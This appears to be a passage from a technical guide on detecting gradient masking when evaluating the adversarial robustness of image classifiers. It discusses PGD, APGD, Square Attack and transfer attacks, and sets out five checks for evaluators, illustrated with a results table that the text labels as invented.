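If all 250 steps were perpendicular to one another, the attack would end only 0.3 × √250, or 4.7, from the image, although the lengths of its steps add up to 75. If neighbouring steps had a cosine of −0.2 and all other pairs were perpendicular, it would end 3.7 away, having used about half of its budget. Negative cosines are also typical of overshooting, so shorter steps might have made the attack stronger.

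Zou and colleagues prove upper limits on how far the loss can rise and the margin can fall along one PGD path. These limits help explain why that attack failed, but they don't apply to an attack that takes another path.

#### Adversarial examples that PGD missed

Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. PGD, following the reinforcement-learning network's own gradients with the same ℓ2 budget, had reduced it only to 55.77%. So for at least 47% of test images, PGD missed an adversarial example within the budget.

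The paper's ℓ∞ results are equally direct evidence that the ℓ2 attack missed adversarial examples. If none of an image's 3,072 pixel values changes by more than 16/255, the whole change has an ℓ2 length of at most 16/255 × √3072, or 3.48, so every example from an ℓ∞ attack at 16/255 also fits within an ℓ2 budget of 3.5. The ℓ∞ attack left 4.18% accuracy on the reinforcement-learning network, while the ℓ2 attack at 3.5 left 65.52%. The ℓ2 attack therefore missed an adversarial example within its budget for at least 61% of test images.

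The ℓ2 attack was also weak on the ordinary network, where the corresponding figures were 0.29% and 14.26%. On an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18, it left 67.61% accuracy at a budget of 7.0. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks. A weak attack is a better explanation, because adversarial examples from another ResNet-18 lowered accuracy to 58.02%.

With APGD on cross-entropy, the advantage of reinforcement learning nearly disappeared, at 16.71% accuracy compared with 15.42%. The budget probably changed too, so this doesn't show how much APGD alone improved on PGD. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without naming a norm, but the APGD results for all four types of training are within 2.3 points of those from ℓ∞ PGD at 8/255.

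#### The case for adding adversarial training

Zou and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They propose combining it with adversarial training, which moves the decision boundary away from the images and so would leave fewer adversarial examples to find.

On CIFAR-10, the combination did better than adversarial training alone. Its lowest accuracy in the AutoAttack results was 32.41%, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. On examples computed on the ordinary network, its accuracy was 30.88%, compared with 9.53%.

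The transferred examples don't use the defended network's gradients, so these gains can't come only from making PGD less effective. Longer training may account for part of them, since the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100. On CIFAR-100 the advantage was much smaller (15.14% compared with 13.95%), and accuracy on unmodified images was almost seven points lower.

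PGD also still overestimates the combination's robustness. Accuracy was 48.63% under ℓ2 PGD at a budget of 7.0, but only 8.49% under the ℓ∞ attack at 16/255, whose examples all fit within that ℓ2 budget. An evaluator should therefore judge the combination by its results under stronger attacks, not this version of PGD.

### Masking that depends on the random seed in TRADES

Gradient masking can appear in one training run and not in another with the same settings. Li and colleagues found this with TRADES on CIFAR-100. In the misleading run described earlier, accuracy was 28.7% under ten-step PGD but 12.2% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It was about 19% under each of the three gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack. In the normal run, accuracy was about 24% under both PGD and Square Attack.

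A run counted as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD than under Square Attack. With batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable when the TRADES penalty had a weight of 1, seven were at a weight of 3, and none were at a weight of 6. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made masking more common. A researcher who trains one network and tests it only with PGD could easily publish a false claim of robustness.

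#### Detecting it from the gradients

Li and colleagues tracked the step-wise gradient cosine, the average cosine between the gradient signs at every pair of steps in an attack. In the epoch when masking began, this average fell sharply and FOSC, which measures how far a run is from a stationary point, rose sharply. They chose FOSC as the better detector.

The average cosine over all pairs of gradients can hide how an attack failed. If every gradient sign reverses at each of ten steps, successive gradients have a cosine of −1, but the average over all 45 pairs is only −0.11 because gradients two steps apart have a cosine of 1. Recording both values lets an evaluator distinguish regular overshooting from unrelated gradients. Neither value proves masking, since Durgule's two models had very different cosines but similar robustness.

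#### Curing it during training

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the attack used in training. That attack increases the difference between the predictions on the original and altered images, which is the same difference the TRADES penalty reduces. The network can therefore learn to defeat the attack without becoming robust. When they replaced it with ordinary PGD on cross-entropy, the instability almost disappeared, but accuracy on unmodified images fell from about 53% to 50%.

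Some runs recovered on their own after a large change to the weights. To imitate this, Li and colleagues check FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also never select a checkpoint whose FOSC is too high.

On the seeds that had been unstable, this cut the average gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack from 14.7 points to 4.5, close to the 4.3 points of normal runs. Accuracy fell from 27.6% to 24.5% under PGD but rose from 12.9% to 20.0% under AutoAttack. The change therefore made the networks more robust, although they would have seemed less robust if tested with PGD alone.

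### Five checks in order

The evaluator can run the following checks on a finished model. If a check fails, the evaluator should repair the attack and repeat the earlier checks. The lowest accuracy found so far remains an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

#### 1. Raise the budget until the attack has to succeed

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. A deterministic model gives that grey image one label, so its robust accuracy on a balanced ten-class test set can't exceed 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy should be 0% for any model that predicts more than one class. If the measured robust accuracy stays well above these limits, the attack is failing.

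Accuracy should also never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. A very slow fall is a warning sign, as with the reinforcement-learning network, whose accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell only from 71.17% at a budget of 0.5 to 55.77% at 7.0.

A pass shows that the attack can find large harmful changes. It may still miss small ones.

#### 2. Use more steps and restarts

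When the attack is rerun with more iterations, accuracy should fall slightly and then level off. If it keeps falling, the original attack was too short. If FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, PGD is probably stuck, and the evaluator should revisit the step size.

The loss can level off before the attack has found the worst case. A fixed step size can cause this, and every restart may follow equally misleading gradients.

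#### 3. Change the loss

Attacks using cross-entropy and a margin or DLR loss should usually give results within a few points of each other. A large difference means that the weaker loss gave a poor direction or its gradient rounded to zero.

Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, propose a defence that rescales activations inside an adversarially trained network. To rule out gradient masking, they increased PGD to 200 steps and the perturbation budget to 64/255, and accuracy fell in both tests. Square Attack was also weaker than the gradient-based attacks, as expected when gradients are not masked.

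On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, however, adding the defence raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. Changing the loss would have given reason to doubt the PGD result sooner. A 30-step attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss left the defended network with 52.33% accuracy, compared with 57.01% under 100-step PGD on cross-entropy. On the undefended network, the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly weaker than PGD. The defence may well help by a few points, but most of its gain under PGD disappeared under AutoAttack.

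Agreement between losses leaves one large gap. Every loss uses the network's derivatives, so a shattered layer can defeat them all.

#### 4. Run an attack without gradients

A gradient-free attack has less information than a gradient attack, so it should do worse. In the 2020 tests by Croce and Hein, Square Attack usually left accuracy six to ten points higher than targeted APGD did on conventional adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. If a gradient-free attack does clearly better, the gradients are misleading. On the Atzmon network, Square Attack left 47.99% accuracy, while APGD on cross-entropy left 79.67%.

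When a black-box attack beats a gradient attack by only a small margin, that is weaker evidence that the model's robustness is false. Square Attack beat targeted APGD on eight of nine MNIST models, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. One of those models kept 93.97% accuracy under Square Attack, and a formal proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so almost all of its measured robustness was real.

Athalye and colleagues also suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack failed, that attack needs repair.

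A failed gradient-free attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, because random search can easily miss rare errors in a space with thousands of dimensions. For example, the Feature Scatter model had 59.12% accuracy under Square Attack, which is gradient-free, but 36.64% under AutoAttack.

#### 5. Transfer examples from other models

The evaluator attacks other networks and tests the resulting images on the model. Good networks to attack include ones of the same design, with both ordinary and adversarial training. Their images should fool the model less often than images made by attacking the model directly. If they fool it more often, as they did with reinforcement learning, the model's gradients are misleading.

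Accuracy on transferred examples can still greatly overstate a network's robustness. On the adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding, transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67%, which cast doubt on the reported 80%, but the repaired gradient attack then lowered it to 30%. A network may also withstand transferred examples only because it makes different mistakes from the network used to create them.

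### An invented set of results

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a deterministic ten-class model with images of CIFAR-10 size.

| Attack | ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84 |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 40 steps | 8/255 | 58 |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 40 steps | 128/255 | 2 |
| PGD on cross-entropy, 1,000 steps, 10 restarts | 8/255 | 57 |
| PGD on margin loss, 40 steps | 8/255 | 48 |
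| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 8/255 | 51 |
| Transfer from an adversarially trained network | 8/255 | 66 |
| Worst result for each image at 8/255 | 8/255 | 45 |

The model passes the first check, because 128/255 is just over 0.5 and accuracy is well below 10%. It also passes the second, because using 250 times as many gradients lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. An evaluator who stopped there would report a robust accuracy of 57%.

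Changing the loss lowers accuracy by another nine points, so cross-entropy was a poor loss for this attack. To find out why, the evaluator can rescale the logits and run cross-entropy again. If accuracy then falls to about 48%, the original gradient was probably rounding to zero, though rescaling also changes the gradient's direction, which could contribute to the drop.

Square Attack beats both cross-entropy runs, which confirms the problem with that loss. As expected, it is weaker than the margin attack, but by only three points. The gap is usually larger for a robust network with images like these, so the margin attack probably misses some examples too. The transferred examples show no sign of masking.

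Combining the attacks image by image gives a robust accuracy of 45%, so the other attacks fooled the model on an additional 3% of images that the margin attack missed. The evaluator should next run APGD against each wrong class in turn. Until then, the results show only that robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 45%.
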